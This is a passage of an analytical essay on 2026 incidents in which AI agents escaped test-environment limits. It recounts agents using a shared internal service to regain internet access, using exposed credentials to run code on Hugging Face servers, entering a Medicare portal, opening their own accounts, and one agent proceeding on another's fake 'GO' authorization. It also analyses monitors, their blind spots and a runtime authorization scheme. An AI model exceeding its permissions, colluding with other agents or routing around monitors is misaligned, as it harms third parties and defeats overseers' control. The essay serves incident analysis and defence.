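OpenAI had disabled internet access in many of its training and test environments and meant most agents to work separately. The agents got around both limits through a shared internal service, where they left messages for one another. The service had limited permission to use the internet for its own work, and it became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, when the agents got it to make connections for them.

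An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed the use of exposed credentials for four accounts on four other public services.

A household agent could gain access in a similar way if it found a door code in an old email to a cleaner. The householder could narrow the agent's token to fifteen minutes, or revoke it, and the code would still open the door. If $A(P)$ is again the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, and $B$ is everything the agent can do by routes the monitor doesn't cover, then the agent's full reach is

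$$E = A(P) \cup B.$$

Narrowing a permission shrinks $A(P)$, and withdrawing every permission empties it. Neither changes $B$.

After the agents' activity crashed the internal service, OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by rebuilding the service, revoking the agents' credentials and tightening access. The rebuilt service was running by 8 July, and on the same day agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

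The agents also invented permissions for one another. One had paused because it judged that its next step would do unauthorized harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although nobody with the authority to approve the step had done so. A monitor that accepts only authenticated grants would have ignored the message, but it could have stopped the agent only if it controlled the route the agent was using. Some agents refused to join in after reading the board.

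### A legitimate destination, misused

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task on medical spending. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), the agent used a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, publishes spending figures there. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

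OpenAI told the agency that its model had got into the portal through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. A list of approved websites for this task might well have included the portal, and a monitor that checked only the destination would then have allowed the connection. To prevent the breach, the monitor would have had to examine the requests themselves, or the portal would have had to reject them.

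The damage appears to have been small. The government said the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or retained access. But the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

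### Finding out too late

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who responded to the crash in July didn't know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to the agents' activity.

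By then, others had cut off some of the access. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

The Australian case moved much more slowly:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
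| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

Since OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, revoking the agent's permission faster would have made little difference. Faster notice would have let the agency close the security hole weeks earlier. As in the Drift theft, late discovery and reporting mattered more than slow revocation.

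OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it wasn't using on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

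### Accounts an agent opens for itself

Agents created some of the access in these cases themselves. Mythos 5 opened an email account and used it to open another account, from which it published its code. Nobody can name an account in a grant before it exists, and revoking the agent's original permission doesn't close the account.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a second check between obtaining a resource and using it. Suppose the householder lets the agent open an account with the courier firm to rearrange deliveries:

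1. The monitor approves the request to open an account, and the firm creates it.
2. The login details go into a vault that the agent can't read.
3. A program called a resolver obtains a reliable record from the firm of what the account can do. It turns out that the account can rearrange deliveries and also authorize drivers to enter the house.
4. The monitor compares this with the householder's grant. The grant doesn't cover letting drivers in, so the account stays in the vault.
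5. If the account had passed, the agent would have received a handle to it, and the monitor would have checked each use again at the moment the action took effect.

The usual checks can miss this problem because they cover only the transaction. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent has permission to spend \$20 on a computer that can only read certain data. The price, payment and delivery are correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credentials.

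The monitor also considers the new resource together with those the agent already has. If $H$ is the set of active resources, $x$ is the new one and $\Phi$ is the rule in the grant, the monitor can activate $x$ only if

$$\Phi(H \cup \{x\}) = \text{true}.$$

An agent that is allowed one helper therefore can't evade the rule by signing up for four free ones under different names. A refund doesn't entitle the agent to another account either, because it may still be able to use the refunded one.

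Zhu and Wang tested this with 60 scripted cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The system accepted all 20 legitimate cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, they connected parts of real agent software to containers (isolated environments for running programs) on a local machine. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization.

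In the tests, no language model chose the actions and no outside company supplied the resources. The tests therefore show that the software followed its rules in cases its designers had anticipated, but not that it would withstand an agent looking for a way around those rules.

Getting reliable information about a new resource may be the harder problem. Zhu and Wang searched 32 published descriptions of agent and payment systems for the 39 facts their check needs about each one. Of the 1,248 facts they looked for, 1,230 were missing. A courier firm would need to provide a trustworthy statement of what an account can do, or somebody would have to build software to determine it.

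The scheme also assumes that the agent obtains and uses every resource through the monitor. Zhu and Wang exclude direct network access from the guarantee, but Mythos 5 had such access, so the monitor would never have received the login details of the accounts that the model opened. If the monitor had been the only way out of the test environment, a simple ban on internet access would have been enough to stop the attack. The proposal is more useful for agents that have a legitimate reason to open accounts than for agents that were never meant to reach the internet.

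### Evidence of physical harm

The reported harm in all four cases was to data and computer systems. This is weak evidence about the safety of machines, because none of the agents was assigned to control one. The Gemini demonstration did reach household devices, but the researchers intended it to.

Trials of agents with physical equipment leave much of the risk untested. Zhu and Cai note that controlled experiments tend to miss rare hazards, and that companies' previews of their own products often lack independent replication and a full count of attempts.

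The digital cases still matter for physical devices, because many locks and boilers are controlled through online services. An agent that gained an administrator's rights at a lock maker wouldn't need the courier permission to open the front door. The harm would depend partly on limits in the lock itself, such as whether it blocks remote commands outside certain hours. None of the incidents tested such limits.

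### Incidents without a count of use

Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (about 8%). AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, though both investigations involved hacking tests and included Mythos 5.

Much of this difference may come from what each organization counted. All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained access, and its figure doesn't show how many had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among those would be far higher than 0.004%. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts to harm people, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

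Reports of incidents outside such reviews usually lack even a total. Suppose agents do $n$ jobs, each with probability $p$ of an incident, and people discover and disclose a share $d$ of the incidents. The expected number of reports is

$$R = n \times p \times d.$$

A rise in $R$ may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that people have looked harder for incidents. AI companies looked hard in the summer of 2026. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Australian breach in a retrospective review covering billions of test and training runs. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have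 come to light without OpenAI's email. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins by Anthropic's models either.

Public knowledge of incidents also depends on what the companies report. OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). It told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

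Outside reviews help, but someone has to decide what they cover. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. At OpenAI's request, they examined only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

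Entries in incident databases don't always add independent evidence. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), one such entry, contains an AI-generated summary of the case that Anthropic had already disclosed, so counting it separately from Anthropic's report would count the same break-ins twice.

To measure how much a narrower permission reduces risk, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without it. Even a complete list of incidents couldn't provide that comparison. OpenAI did something similar after the incident, using a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is the most useful comparison in the four cases, but it tested a whole package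 of safeguards, so it can't isolate the effect of permissions.

A useful study of the household agent would count ordinary deliveries as well as failures. If 1,000 households let an agent unlock the door once a day for a year, there would be 365,000 unlockings. If none let in the wrong person, and each carried the same independent risk, the true error rate would probably be below about 1 in 120,000. That estimate would hold only if the households noticed and reported every mistake, and it would cover only the attacks tried against them that year.
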